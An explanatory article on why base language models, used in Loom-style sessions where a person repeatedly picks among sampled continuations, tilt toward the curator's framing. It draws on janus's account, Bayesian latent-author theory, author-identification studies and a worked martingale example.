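# How base language models drift toward a curator's framing over long sessions

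## What happens when a person writes with a base model by choosing among its continuations?

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text, without later training to act as an assistant. Given half a recipe, it writes the rest. Some writers and researchers have a base model generate several continuations of a text, and then they keep the one they like and generate again from the longer text. After a few hundred rounds, almost all of the document is text that the model wrote and the person chose. That person is the curator, and a session is one run of generating and choosing that builds a single document.

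Curators' choices reflect their own views. For example, a curator who thinks of cities as living organisms might write an essay on town planning from that view. One of the first five continuations compares roads to arteries, and the curator keeps it. The next five continue a text that now contains this comparison, so two of them might mention metabolism, and the curator keeps the better one. Ten rounds later, the model may be producing little except comparisons to organisms, and the curator may take this as a sign that the idea is good.

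The essay would fill up with organisms even without drift, because the curator keeps picking them. Drift is a change, as the text grows, in how likely the model is to produce candidates that assume the curator's framing, before the curator picks among them. Framing means the premises, vocabulary and emphasis that the curator brings to the subject. If one candidate in five mentions arteries at the first round and four in five do at the twentieth, the output has drifted. If the share is still one in five, the arteries in the essay are due to the curator's selection alone.

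### How a base model produces text

*The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), an introduction to this style of work, describes a base model's training data as an extremely large and varied body of text, typically a significant fraction of the public internet. The model acquired its skills because they helped reduce prediction error on that text, and nobody trained it to be useful. A chat model, the kind behind ChatGPT, has had further training to answer users as an assistant. Without that training, a base model may respond to a short question by repeating it, adding more questions or changing the subject. It works better when the user's text already demonstrates the kind of writing they want, such as a dialogue in which a historical figure has begun to answer.

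The model builds its output one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time. As *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and gives the lengthened text back to the model for the next draw. Because this process, called sampling, is random, two runs from the same text soon diverge.

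*First Cloth* (2026), a note on the first test of a new writing tool, records token probabilities at the point where two continuations of the same opening line diverged. The line put a human and a machine together at a loom, and gpt-4-base, the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote both continuations. The note gives the natural logarithms of the probabilities for the five most likely first tokens and for a sixth that the software sampled. These can be converted to percentages.

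| First token | Log-probability | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| working | −1.88 | 15.3% |
| and | −2.39 | 9.2% |
| weaving | −2.88 | 5.6% |
| the | −3.35 | 3.5% |
| their | −3.58 | 2.8% |
| as | −3.78 | 2.3% |

The five most likely first tokens together hold only about 36 percent of the probability, so nearly two draws in three would pick a different token. The branch that began with "working" became a romance, while the one that began with "as" became a story about a boy whose loom grows into a computer as an old woman becomes more and more distant. The first token did not fully determine these stories, because the later draws were also random, but each of those draws depended on it.

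Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At *T* = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and "working" is about 6.7 times as likely as "as". At *T* = 0.5 it is about 45 times as likely, and at *T* = 1.5 about 3.5 times. *The Compleat Cybornaut* advises staying between 0.5 and a little above 1; above 1.5 the output is gibberish for most purposes, and low settings may make the continuations more repetitive.

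Temperature determines how much a curator's candidates differ. At a setting near zero, five candidates would be nearly identical, and picking one would accomplish nothing. The text also limits the choice. Reynolds and McDonell point out that at some places in a passage the model puts more than 99 percent of the probability on a single token, and forcing a branch there only yields incoherence. Curators have influence where several continuations are plausible.

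A model's context is the text it receives when it predicts the next token, and this is its only memory within a session. The curator's choices don't change the model's weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training. For each new batch, the writing tool sends the whole accumulated text again, up to a maximum length called the context window. The model receives this text as one document and, according to *The Compleat Cybornaut*, makes no explicit distinction between words the user typed and words the model generated earlier (the guide dates this observation to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model).

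When a session outgrows the context window, the oldest text drops out, but a premise introduced there can still influence later continuations. The people who tested Reynolds and McDonell's software found it surprisingly easy to keep long stories consistent, because the text still in the window implied much of what had come before and the curator could pick continuations that agreed with the rest.

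### Loom and the generate-and-keep loop

An ordinary text editor is awkward for this work because each promising alternative needs its own file. Loom, an interface that a researcher writing under the name janus built for GPT-3, stores a session as a tree in which each passage is a node and each alternative continuation is a branch. The user can return to any node and generate new continuations there without losing the other branches. Those branches remain visible to the user, but the model receives only the text on the path from the root to the current node.

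*Cyborgism* (2023), an essay by Nicholas Kees and janus, proposes this kind of close work between person and model as a way to speed up AI safety research, and presents Loom as the typical tool for it. According to the essay, Loom lets users steer the text toward their own goals by pruning branches in which the model makes mistakes or loses track of the context. Seeing many samples from the same starting point also helps users learn, with practice, to anticipate what the model will produce.

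Janus calls the procedure manual iterative rejection sampling. Rejection sampling means generating candidates and discarding those that fail a test, which here is whether janus is satisfied. Batches range from fewer than 5 candidates on average to more than 100, depending on the situation, and a larger batch lets the curator find something closer to what they want. The next choice usually comes within a paragraph. Janus types little, sometimes half a sentence or a single word, and usually steers mostly by selection. The longest branch in janus's collection runs to about 300 pages. Even at two choices a page, it would contain 600 choices guided by one person's taste.

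Other users work with smaller batches. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes how participants in the 2023 AI Safety Camp, a volunteer research programme, tried 5 to 10 continuations near the start of a tree and fewer than 3 a few levels down. This saved time and kept the text on its subject. These curators were therefore most selective early, when the context was short and each passage they kept made up a large part of it.

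The design of the tool affects how much a curator contributes by choosing continuations and how much by writing. Reynolds and McDonell tried successive versions of a branching interface on five users, who wrote the equivalent of thousands of pages with GPT-3. Some versions let people grow coherent passages "through curation alone". When generating was easy and editing was awkward, users came to rely almost exclusively on the model's output. The developers considered this a weakness and were adding features to encourage more human writing. Passive users are the cleaner case for studying drift, because selection is nearly the only way their views can reach the text.

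### Which models curators use in 2026

Janus worked almost exclusively with base models such as davinci, from the GPT-3 family, and code-davinci-002. OpenAI has since withdrawn code-davinci-002. The anonymous, undated guide *Getting Started with Base Models* says only researchers with private access can use gpt-4-base, and *First Cloth* shows it running in a loom program called coloom in June 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for two other old models, davinci-002 and babbage-002.

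That leaves mostly models whose weights anyone can download. The anonymous guide directs beginners to hosted copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Mixtral 8x7B, and to a plug-in that adds a loom to the note-taking program Obsidian. The European Open Source AI Index lists many more base models, including DeepSeek-V3.1-Base and Gemma-3-27B-PT, but a listing isn't evidence that curators use a model. There seems to be no count of how many people write this way or which models they use.

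The word "base" has also become less exact. The guide warns that the Llama models are "annealed" and so less useful for direct work. Annealing is a late stage of training in which developers make progressively smaller adjustments to the weights. VentureBeat reports that developers typically add instruction data (examples of requests and good responses) in the later phases of pretraining. A model released as a base model may therefore already have some of an assistant's manner.

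The American company Arcee has released one large exception, called TrueBase. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a model of 400 billion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens. TrueBase is an earlier snapshot of that model, taken before annealing and before the phases that usually contain instruction data. It would suit an experiment on drift well, but it is unclear whether curators have started using it.

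### Janus's account of a long run of sessions

The fullest first-hand description of this work is janus's, in an appendix to *Cyborgism*. Janus started in the summer of 2020 on AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that was then the only public way to use GPT-3. For the first month or two the output was chaotic, and simulations of historical periods slid into science fiction and psychological horror. But the personalities that janus had set up at the start survived surprisingly well, partly because janus protected them by retrying, cutting short or editing any continuation that spoiled them.

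Then janus wrote a web application that ran many copies of the game in parallel and displayed up to a dozen continuations of the same text. Around that time the simulations went through what janus calls a "phase shift". Isolated insights became chains of insight. The text was increasingly about the machine itself, and characters worked out that they lived inside a simulation. At times janus was almost convinced that the company had swapped in a stronger model, or that the model was learning from their interactions. By janus's account, the weights stayed the same throughout.

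In one story, a character broke off from a fight to explain how someone weaves reality out of branching timelines. Janus forked the story and nudged another character to ask for more. One of the resulting branches contained an operating manual for a "Loom of Time", with a user interface and principles for its operators. Janus had been frustrated for weeks by the lack of a good tool for branching text, and the manual described such a tool as if it already existed, though the real Loom came later. Janus had not chosen the story's premise or expected a manual, but concluded that it could not have appeared "had I not been synchronizing the simulation to my mind" through selection.

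This account is one person's recollection, published more than two years after the events, with nothing to compare it to. Several things changed at about the same time. The batches grew, and the best of twelve candidates will on average be better than the best of two even if the model's tendencies stay the same. Janus also had weeks of practice by then. Selection was not Janus's only influence on the text, because Janus also edited and nudged. And a strange and apt branch is easier to remember than a dull one.

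To tell these explanations apart, janus would have had to save all the candidates at every step, count how many already fit the desired framing before any were chosen, and repeat the session with candidates chosen at random. Without that, the account shows only that an experienced user came to feel that an unchanging model was learning from them, a feeling that either drift or better picking would produce.

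### Choosing as a form of input

*The Compleat Cybornaut* makes a more general claim under the heading "Pruning is implicit conditioning". Pruning a branch means no longer generating from it. The guide argues that even a user who types nothing after the opening prompt passes information to the model by pruning, because the choice of branch determines what text fills the context. It adds that this changes the probabilities of what comes next but not the model's training.

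Part of this can be shown without an experiment. The probabilities for the next token depend on the context, which includes the passage the curator kept, so keeping a different passage would have changed them. The context does not include the rejected passages or any sign that a person chose among candidates. Drift requires two further assumptions: that a run of kept passages makes the model's predictions fit an author who holds the curator's premises, and that the effect grows as the passages accumulate. The guide contains no measurements of either. It is also not independent evidence, since it takes its name for the procedure from janus and draws on the experience of the same small community.

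The guide also describes a change that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. As generated text accumulates, the tone and content of a session move away from those of the original prompt, and the differences amplify, building up what the guide calls "weirdness". A curator who notices that the text has changed over an afternoon may be seeing this drift, the effect of selection, or both. Genre affects how soon anyone notices. In fiction, a reader can take a departure from the opening for the author's decision, while in a scientific paper a single false claim can lead the model to produce a bad paper. The essay on cities as organisms is somewhere in between, and its drift is hard to judge because a reader can mistake the growing dominance of a metaphor for progress in the argument.

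Practitioners mostly regard all this as a benefit, and *Cyborgism* describes the ideal as a system in which only the human steers. But a curator can steer without meaning to and then read the result as a second opinion. How worrying this is depends on how fast the drift builds up (whether it takes five choices or five hundred to tilt the candidates, and whether the tilt levels off) and on whether changing the context interrupts it. Kees and janus give some reason for optimism about the context, since they count among a base model's strengths that a user can easily replace its context and get fresh thoughts, which nobody can do with a human mind. However, the curator's own mind does not reset, and it will be choosing again in the new session. No published experiment appears to have followed the candidates through a curated base-model session from start to finish, so these questions have to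 be answered from the mechanism and from experiments on similar cases.

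## Why would the model treat the kept text as the work of a believer?

A model predicts the next sentence of an essay better if it can tell what sort of essay it is. After the same fact about trees, a forestry manual goes on to planting distances and a spiritual memoir goes on to a lesson about life. Training rewards accurate prediction, so it also rewards any internal computation that picks up such differences from the earlier text. Over a paragraph, the choice of claims, examples and tone depends heavily on who is writing. *Truesight*, an essay on how much models can tell about a writer, calls the writer's identity the strongest predictor of the next token. That is too strong for many individual tokens, since nearly everyone writes the same word after "the United States of".

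The latent author is the kind of writer or document that a model implicitly treats as the source of its context. It may be a particular person, a type of person (a retired engineer with a theory) or a genre such as the tourist brochure. The claim is only that the model's predictions change with the context much as they would if the model kept a running estimate of who was writing. No part of the network has to represent this author explicitly. If the claim is right, a curator who keeps passages that assume a thesis is giving the model evidence that the writer believes it.

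### The prediction as an average over possible authors

Write *c* for the context, *x* for a possible continuation and *a* for a latent author. The prediction is then

$$P(x\mid c)=\sum_a P(x\mid a,c)\,P(a\mid c)$$

The first factor is the probability that author *a*, having written *c*, would go on with *x*. The second is the probability that *a* wrote *c* at all, and it follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

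$$P(a\mid c)=\frac{P(c\mid a)\,P(a)}{\sum_b P(c\mid b)\,P(b)}$$

Here *P*(*a*) is the probability of author *a* before any text, which roughly reflects how common such writing is in the training data, and *P*(*c*|*a*) is the probability that this author would write the context *c*. A new passage makes one author more probable relative to another if the first would be more likely to write it. If both would be equally likely to write it, their relative probability doesn't change, however forceful the passage is.

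Suppose believers in a thesis assert it in most paragraphs and other writers seldom do. As the model assigns a higher probability to the writer being a believer, a larger share of its candidates assert the thesis, which is the drift this account describes.

Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, use the same kind of sum but point out that a model might use only the currently most probable hypothesis instead of averaging. Its output would then change abruptly when a different hypothesis became the most probable. They gave GPT-3.5 models lists of coin flips, of varying length, that repeated a short pattern such as heads, tails, tails. The models produced random-looking flips after short lists but switched sharply to repeating the pattern after longer ones.

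Bigelow and colleagues take the sharp switch as a sign of commitment. But an average over hypotheses also moves fast when every new item strongly favours one of them, so a steep curve doesn't establish the mechanism. The models they tested had also been trained further after the base stage, and a pattern of coin flips is much more clear-cut than an outlook. It is therefore unclear whether a curator would see the candidates tilt gradually or change within a few rounds.

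### Where this account comes from

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) proposed the account in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its context without any change to its weights. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and then "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word, though nobody trained it on lists like this. They argue that real documents stay coherent over long stretches because each has a hidden concept. A short biography, for instance, usually goes from name to nationality to occupation. A model has to infer the concept from the earlier sentences to predict the later ones, and it does the same when a list of examples shares a concept.

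To prove something about this, they imagined a simplified world. Each training document starts with the random choice of a concept θ. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits tokens as it goes. The language model is assumed to have learned the resulting distribution perfectly. A prompt consists of *n* examples, *S<sub>n</sub>*, and an unfinished one, *x*<sub>test</sub>, all from one concept θ*. The proof compares each rival concept θ with θ* by the average log-likelihood ratio per example:

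$$r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(S_n,x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta)}{p(S_n,x_{\text{test}}\mid\theta^*)}$$

In the average over concepts, the term for the rival concept θ includes the factor exp(*n·r<sub>n</sub>*(θ)). If *r<sub>n</sub>*(θ) settles at a negative number, this factor shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and θ* eventually determines the prediction.

A list of separate examples makes the shared concept harder to infer because it contains jumps that are rare in training documents, such as the one from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues show that the model still infers the right concept if each example carries more information about it than these jumps can obscure. Longer examples help because they carry more information. The jumps should be less of a problem in a curated session, because the model generated each passage to follow the last. But the theorem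 applies as the number of examples goes to infinity, so it doesn't establish how many kept passages would be enough.

They tested the idea on an artificial dataset called GINC, which has 1,000 training documents, about 10 million tokens, generated from five concepts. They trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) and LSTMs, an older type, and gave them prompts with 0 to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. Accuracy rose with both the number and the length of the examples. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 of the longest examples, accuracy was 60 percent for a transformer with 4 layers, 81 percent with 12 and 85 percent with 16.

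Other runs tested whether the hidden concepts were responsible. When all the training documents came from a single concept, extra examples in the prompt no longer helped. In-context learning also failed when the transitions between tokens in the training documents were random, so exposure to every possible sequence was not enough. Rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, so a session may depend on the order in which the curator keeps passages as well as on what they contain.

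The model could not adapt to prompts from five concepts absent from training, and this failure is more awkward for the account. A curator with a truly original thesis might likewise match no author in the training data. However, five concepts is very few. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from hidden sources such as loaded dice. When training included many different sources, the models also learned to predict new ones, using statistics of the context such as how often each face had come up. A base model's training data are far more varied than either experiment's.

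Yan and colleagues also looked inside the networks. With three dice, they could calculate the exact Bayesian probability of each die after every roll. In the middle layers, the network's activity was close to a mixture of three fixed patterns, one per die, and the proportions closely followed the exact probabilities. When the researchers replaced these proportions with random ones, the outputs moved toward the predictions implied by the random proportions. So a network trained only to predict the next token can learn to do something close to this averaging, at least when the possible sources are few and simple.

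They extended the analysis to personas in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model. Its context was a list of statements, all from the same one of three personas. That persona's share on the internal measure rose from one third before any statements to 0.95 by 128 statements. The researchers had no exact answer to check this against, and they did not intervene on the model. Still, the list resembles a curated context in one respect, because every item fits a single outlook.

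### How much models can tell about real writers

In the best-known demonstration with a base model, an informal one, Janus gave gpt-4-base a comment from an online discussion, followed by the words "comment by", and recorded the probabilities for the next token. When the comment was by gwern, a prolific essayist on AI, the model assigned about 92 percent of the probability to tokens that begin his name. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 study of how much a chat model can infer about essay writers, gives the comment's length as 300 words.

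After a comment by another participant, Beth Barnes, the model gave the token "Beth" a probability of about 6 percent, making it the fourth most likely. This was roughly 1,100 times its probability after gwern's comment, so the text carried a lot of information about her. The weaker base model davinci-002 gave gwern's name little more than 1 percent. Two comments are too few to generalize from, and someone whose writing is all over the internet is an easy case. But the test is the right kind, because the model was predicting the name as the next word of a document.

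*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test. Five recent models had to identify the author of each text from that text alone, without web access or a list of candidates. One set consisted of 15,136 peer reviews by 3,342 reviewers for the machine learning conference ICML 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 percent of the reviews, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 5 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 also found the username behind 31 percent of recent Reddit comments.

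Success depended on familiarity with the author. Claude Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92 percent of stories by authors it claimed to know well, and of none of the 91 stories by unknown authors. Desai and colleagues also found that having an AI paraphrase a text only partly hid its author, because clues in the content remained. This matters for curated text because the model writes the prose and the curator mostly chooses the content. However, all five models were chat models answering a direct question, and a base model in a session is never asked one.

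Drift doesn't require the model to name the curator, and few curators are famous enough for it to do so. A comment under *Language Models Model Us* describes a prompt with which GPT-3 guessed which famous authors an unknown writer most resembled. For drift, the model would only need to place the writer near others with similar views. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this by asking GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to tell Republicans from Democrats by their posts, including posts on subjects other than politics. On non-political Reddit posts, where guessing scores 0.5, GPT-4o scored 0.61 from a single text and 0.80 when the researchers combined its most confident judgments across several texts by the same user.

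More text therefore gave a clearer picture of the writer's views. But Lee and colleagues combined the separate answers themselves, by vote, so the gain doesn't show that a model makes equally good use of one long context. Both models were also chat models.

Correct answers about a writer also don't prove that a model represents the writer as a person. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reexamines a 2024 experiment that used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes recovered users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat-13B with scores of 0.94 to 0.98. Classifiers that used only the wording of the conversations, with no language model, scored 0.92 to 0.98. The probes' high scores therefore can't establish that the model had built a picture of its user, though they don't rule it out.

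The same doubt applies to drift, because a model that only picked up the curator's vocabulary would still produce more of that vocabulary. If the latent-author account is right, the candidates should also start to include premises and attitudes that such a writer would typically hold but that the context has not yet mentioned.

Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, did test six base models, but on a different question, whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes of the models' internal states separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The models also adjusted their answers too little when the prompt told them how common AI texts were, so they were not following Bayes' rule exactly. These results show that base models can carry information about a text's origin without using it when asked.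 Drift depends on whether they use it when continuing the text, and of these tests only janus's two comments come close to checking that.

### What the context leaves out

A curator might have the thesis that forests remember past droughts. In one batch of five candidates, one passage asserts the thesis, one quotes a botanist who doubts it, one lists rainfall figures, one turns into a dialogue, and one is about timber prices instead. The curator keeps the first. After twenty such rounds, the model has generated a hundred passages, but the context contains only the twenty that suited the curator. Those twenty read like the work of one person who returns to the same idea on every page, while the full hundred would read like the work of an undecided writer or several writers.

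The eighty rejected passages are not in the context, so they can't correct this impression. In the formula, *P*(*c*|*a*) is the probability that an author would write the context. A writer with mixed views would be very unlikely to produce these twenty passages in a row, while a believer could easily do so. The probability that the author is a believer therefore rises, even though the passages came from a source with mixed output and a person who filtered it.

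A model's predictions could take into account the possibility that someone selected the text, since its training data include plenty of selected text, such as campaign leaflets and pages of customer testimonials. But this would not do much to stop the drift, because a model that recognised the filter would predict more of what the filter lets through. A leaflet that has printed twenty glowing testimonials, for example, will probably print another. The difference would be in whether the text implied a source who believed what it said or one who had selected it.

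### Three passages about a forest

Suppose the curator first keeps this passage: "Beeches that came through the great drought now shed their leaves earlier in dry summers. It is tempting to call this memory." Many kinds of writer could have produced it, including a science journalist, a forester with literary ambitions, or a sceptic about to argue against calling it memory.

The second reads: "The seedlings beneath them have never known a drought, yet they shed early too. The old trees have passed something on." The hedge is gone, and a careful ecologist would probably have mentioned shade, soil or inheritance before reaching this conclusion. The writer is therefore less likely to be a careful ecologist, and more likely to be a believer, a memoirist or a novelist.

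The third passage is "Botanists avoid the word memory because it would oblige them to ask what else a forest knows." The writer now attributes a motive to the opposition and has moved from memory to knowledge. People with a cause do this much more often than journalists do. Writers of sentences like this also tend to write about suppressed research or a forest's intentions, so the next passage might plausibly include either, though neither has come up so far. The curator may have kept all three passages because they were well phrased, and may regard the thesis as only an attractive metaphor, but nothing in the context shows this.

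### What else the document could be

A sincere essay is only one kind of document that could contain these three passages. The alternatives predict different continuations:

| Kind of document | Why the passages fit | What would probably follow | Would it echo the curator's thesis? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere essay | The author argues for the thesis | More cases and firmer claims | Yes |
| Novel with a believing narrator | Narrators can be certain of anything | Scenes, other characters, the cost of the belief | Often, as one character's view |
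| Satire | The third passage is close to parody | Absurder claims, until the joke is plain | In its words, but to mock it |
| Crank's manifesto | It accuses the experts | Enemies, hidden evidence, a theory of everything | Yes, with premises the curator may not share |
| Debate | One side is making its opening speech | A reply from the other side | Only in that side's speeches |
| Essay with a reversal | It makes an error attractive before correcting it | The measurements that refute the thesis | Not after the turn |

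So three credulous passages don't commit the model to a believer as the author. At this point, a good share of the candidates could still contradict the thesis. But the curator will tend to discard the botanist's reply and the refuting measurements when they appear. Debates rarely go thirty pages without the opponent speaking, and most essays with a planned reversal reach it sooner than that. As the session goes on, the model should therefore assign less probability to the text being a debate or an essay of this kind.

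Fiction is harder to rule out. A novel can keep to a believer's point of view for hundreds of pages, and its text may be almost indistinguishable from a sincere essay's. Satire also remains a possible source if it is deadpan throughout. The curator's choices may even make a manifesto a more likely source, since manifestos rarely address objections. In that case the model would drift past the curator's own position, toward a writer who holds it more aggressively.

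A reversal can also remain possible for longer than a simple running estimate would suggest. Yan and colleagues trained a transformer on sequences containing brackets, each of which had to close eventually. The number of brackets still open left 58 to 84 percent of the variation in the network's internal state unexplained, while the full sequence of brackets left only about 3 percent. Similarly, an essay that opens with "for years I was certain that forests remember" suggests a later change of mind. A model may keep track of that phrase through many pages of apparent belief, and a single number for how much the author believes would not capture it.

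The model could also infer that a machine wrote the text, which is nearly true. Laubrock's probes suggest that base models carry information about whether a machine wrote a text. According to janus, one possible consequence of author inference is that a model recognises itself as the author of the text it is generating. The candidates might then take on the habits of machine-written prose or start to discuss the machine, regardless of the curator's views on forests.

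### Predicting a belief and having evidence for it

A base model that gives high probability to a believer's next sentence is predicting how a document continues, just as a historian can write the next paragraph of a flat-earther's pamphlet without learning anything about the shape of the Earth. With the same weights, the model could write the botanist's objections if they were likely to come next in the document.

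The kept passages raise the probability that the text's author believes that forests remember. This is easy to confuse with the probability that forests do remember, which the passages would raise only if they were more likely to end up in the context when the thesis is true than when it is false. But the session adds no new observations of forests. The passages come from fixed weights and the curator's taste, and a curator who keeps what appeals to them would keep much the same passages whether or not the thesis is true.

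The curator's choices do sometimes carry evidence. If a forest ecologist discards whatever conflicts with field data, the choices reflect that data, but the ecologist already had it. A candidate may also cite a real experiment that the curator had never heard of. That could be valuable once someone has checked it, although a curator who is attached to the thesis may already have discarded a candidate that cited an experiment against it.

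A model can contain information about whether a statement is true without using it in what it writes. Laubrock also gave the six base models short true and false statements, some of them with negations. Probes recovered the truth of the negated statements almost perfectly in every model, yet several models did not use this information in their answers. A speculative thesis may have no such clear internal marker, since the training data contain conflicting views about it. The confidence of a long curated text is therefore poor evidence of what the model would support, even if twenty of its passages favour the thesis.

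## Why does selection cause drift when plain sampling need not?

A long text can settle on a point of view even when nobody chooses among the continuations, because the first few passages may happen to favour it. So a curator whose session has taken on their premises can't tell from that session alone whether their choices were responsible. Selection changes how often sessions end up on the curator's side.

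The easiest case to analyse is an ideal predictor, which follows Bayes' rule exactly and samples each continuation from its own unaltered probabilities (a temperature of 1). As it adds its own text to the context, the probability it assigns to each latent author may rise or fall in any one run, but the average over many runs stays the same. That average can change if a person chooses which text to add.

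### Why unselected text leaves the average unchanged

Suppose the context is *c* and the predictor adds a passage *x*. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a latent author *a* changes from *P*(*a*|*c*) to

$$P(a\mid c,x)=\frac{P(x\mid a,c)\,P(a\mid c)}{P(x\mid c)}$$

The predictor draws *x* with probability *P*(*x*|*c*), so the average of this new value over all the passages it might have drawn is

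$$\sum_x P(x\mid c)\,\frac{P(x\mid a,c)\,P(a\mid c)}{P(x\mid c)}=P(a\mid c)\sum_x P(x\mid a,c)=P(a\mid c)$$

The factor *P*(*x*|*c*) cancels because the predictor writes the passage with the same probabilities that it uses to interpret it. The last sum equals 1 because it covers every passage that author *a* could write. The expected new probability therefore equals the old one, which makes the probability a martingale. The same argument applies to each later passage, so the expected value after a thousand passages is still the starting value.

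*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the property with a drug trial. Halfway through a trial of 100 patients, a company has a language model invent the results for the other 50. The invented results contain no information beyond the real results and what the model had already learned in training. They should therefore leave the model's prediction for the next patient unchanged when averaged over many invented sets. If the prediction moves on average, the model has produced apparent knowledge from nothing. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination, and they observed it in real models in some settings.

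Their version of the property applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as patients in a trial. An essay's passages do have an order, but the derivation above still holds because it is about the probability of the author and doesn't assume anything about how one passage resembles the next.

An author's probability can change a lot in individual runs even if its average across runs stays constant. Doob's theorem, a standard result about martingales, implies that this probability will almost always settle at some final value as the text grows. If the possible authors write differently enough, that value is close to 0 or 1. So an ideal predictor settles on one author even without selection, but it settles on an author who starts at 10 percent in only about 10 percent of runs.

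### A believer, a sceptic and four candidates

The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from any model. Suppose there are only two possible authors. A believer in the memory of forests endorses the premise in 80 percent of passages, and a sceptic does so in 20 percent, perhaps when summarising what enthusiasts think. Each author's passages are independent of one another. At the start, there is a 10 percent probability that the author is the believer.

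The probability that the next passage endorses the premise is

$$0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.20=0.26$$

If it does, the believer's probability rises to 0.08/0.26, or 31 percent. If it doesn't, the probability falls to 0.02/0.74, or 2.7 percent. Without selection, the average is 0.26 × 0.308 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 0.10, as the derivation requires.

Now a curator reads four candidates and keeps one that endorses the premise if any of them does. All four fail to endorse it with probability 0.74<sup>4</sup> = 0.30, so the kept passage endorses it with probability 0.70. The predictor treats this passage like any other, so the believer's probability still moves to either 0.308 or 0.027. But the average is now 0.70 × 0.308 + 0.30 × 0.027 = 0.22, more than double the believer's probability before this single choice.

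The predictor applies Bayes' rule correctly but wrongly assumes that the author wrote only one passage. Suppose, in a similar case, that a magazine reader knows one author wrote four drafts and the editor printed an endorsing draft if there was one. A believer would write at least one such draft 99.8 percent of the time, and a sceptic would do so 59 percent of the time. The printed draft therefore multiplies the odds that the author is a believer by only 1.7, whereas a single unselected passage would multiply them by 4. The reader's estimate that the author is a believer should rise from 10 to 16 percent, but the predictor's rises to 31 percent.

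Even 16 percent would be too high in a session, because the predictor itself writes the drafts. Someone who knew this would learn nothing about any author from the drafts.

### What happens when the choices repeat

Each endorsing passage multiplies the odds of the believer by 0.80/0.20, or 4. The odds start at 1:9 and rise to 4:9, then 16:9, and so on. The next table follows a curator who generates one candidate at a time and keeps the first that endorses the premise.

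| Endorsing passages kept | Probability of the believer | Chance that the next candidate endorses | Candidates needed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 26% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 31% | 38% | 2.6 |
| 2 | 64% | 58% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 1.4 |
| 4 | 97% | 78% | 1.3 |

The third column shows the drift, but the curator will probably notice the fourth. At first they had to discard about three candidates for every one they kept, and four passages later most candidates are usable. They could easily think, as janus almost did in 2020, that the model has improved or begun to understand them.

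The chance of an endorsing candidate can't go above 80 percent, because even a believer leaves the premise out of one passage in five. But the odds that the author is a believer keep multiplying by 4. A curator who counted endorsing candidates would see the drift level off after about four passages, even though those odds were still rising.

Without selection, the predictor would still write four endorsing passages in a row in about 4 percent of runs, and its probabilities would then be exactly those in the last row. With this curator, that happens in every run.

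The illustration probably exaggerates the speed of drift because it treats each passage as independent evidence. Any author who has written one paragraph about trees that remember droughts is more likely to write a second. Even a sceptic who has begun to summarise the enthusiasts' case may well continue for a page. Later passages would then multiply the odds by less than 4, and the curator would need more of them to reach the same point.

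### How many candidates it takes to reverse the direction

Log-odds are convenient here because each endorsing passage raises them by ln 4, about 1.39, and every other passage lowers them by the same amount. But these equal steps change the probability by unequal amounts. From 10 percent, an endorsing passage raises the probability by 21 percentage points, while any other passage lowers it by only 7.

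This means that without selection the average log-odds can fall while the average probability stays constant. Starting from 10 percent, most unselected sessions move a little toward the sceptic and a few move a long way toward the believer. The log-odds show what happens in a typical session, and selection reverses their direction once the kept passage is more likely than not to endorse the premise. If the believer's probability is *p* and the curator sees *n* candidates, the average change per kept passage is

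$$\ln 4\,\bigl[1-2(1-m)^n\bigr],\qquad m=0.2+0.6p$$

where *m* is the chance that any one candidate endorses the premise.

| Starting probability of the believer | 1 candidate (no selection) | 2 candidates | 3 candidates | 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.82 | −0.36 | about 0 | +0.28 |
| 10% | −0.67 | −0.13 | +0.26 | +0.55 |
| 50% | 0 | +0.69 | +1.04 | +1.21 |

With two candidates and a starting probability of 10 percent, the log-odds still fall slightly on average, although the average probability rises to 15 percent. By the end of a long session, the believer's probability is close to 100 percent in about 54 percent of cases, compared with 10 percent of cases without selection. With three candidates, this happens in about 96 percent of cases.

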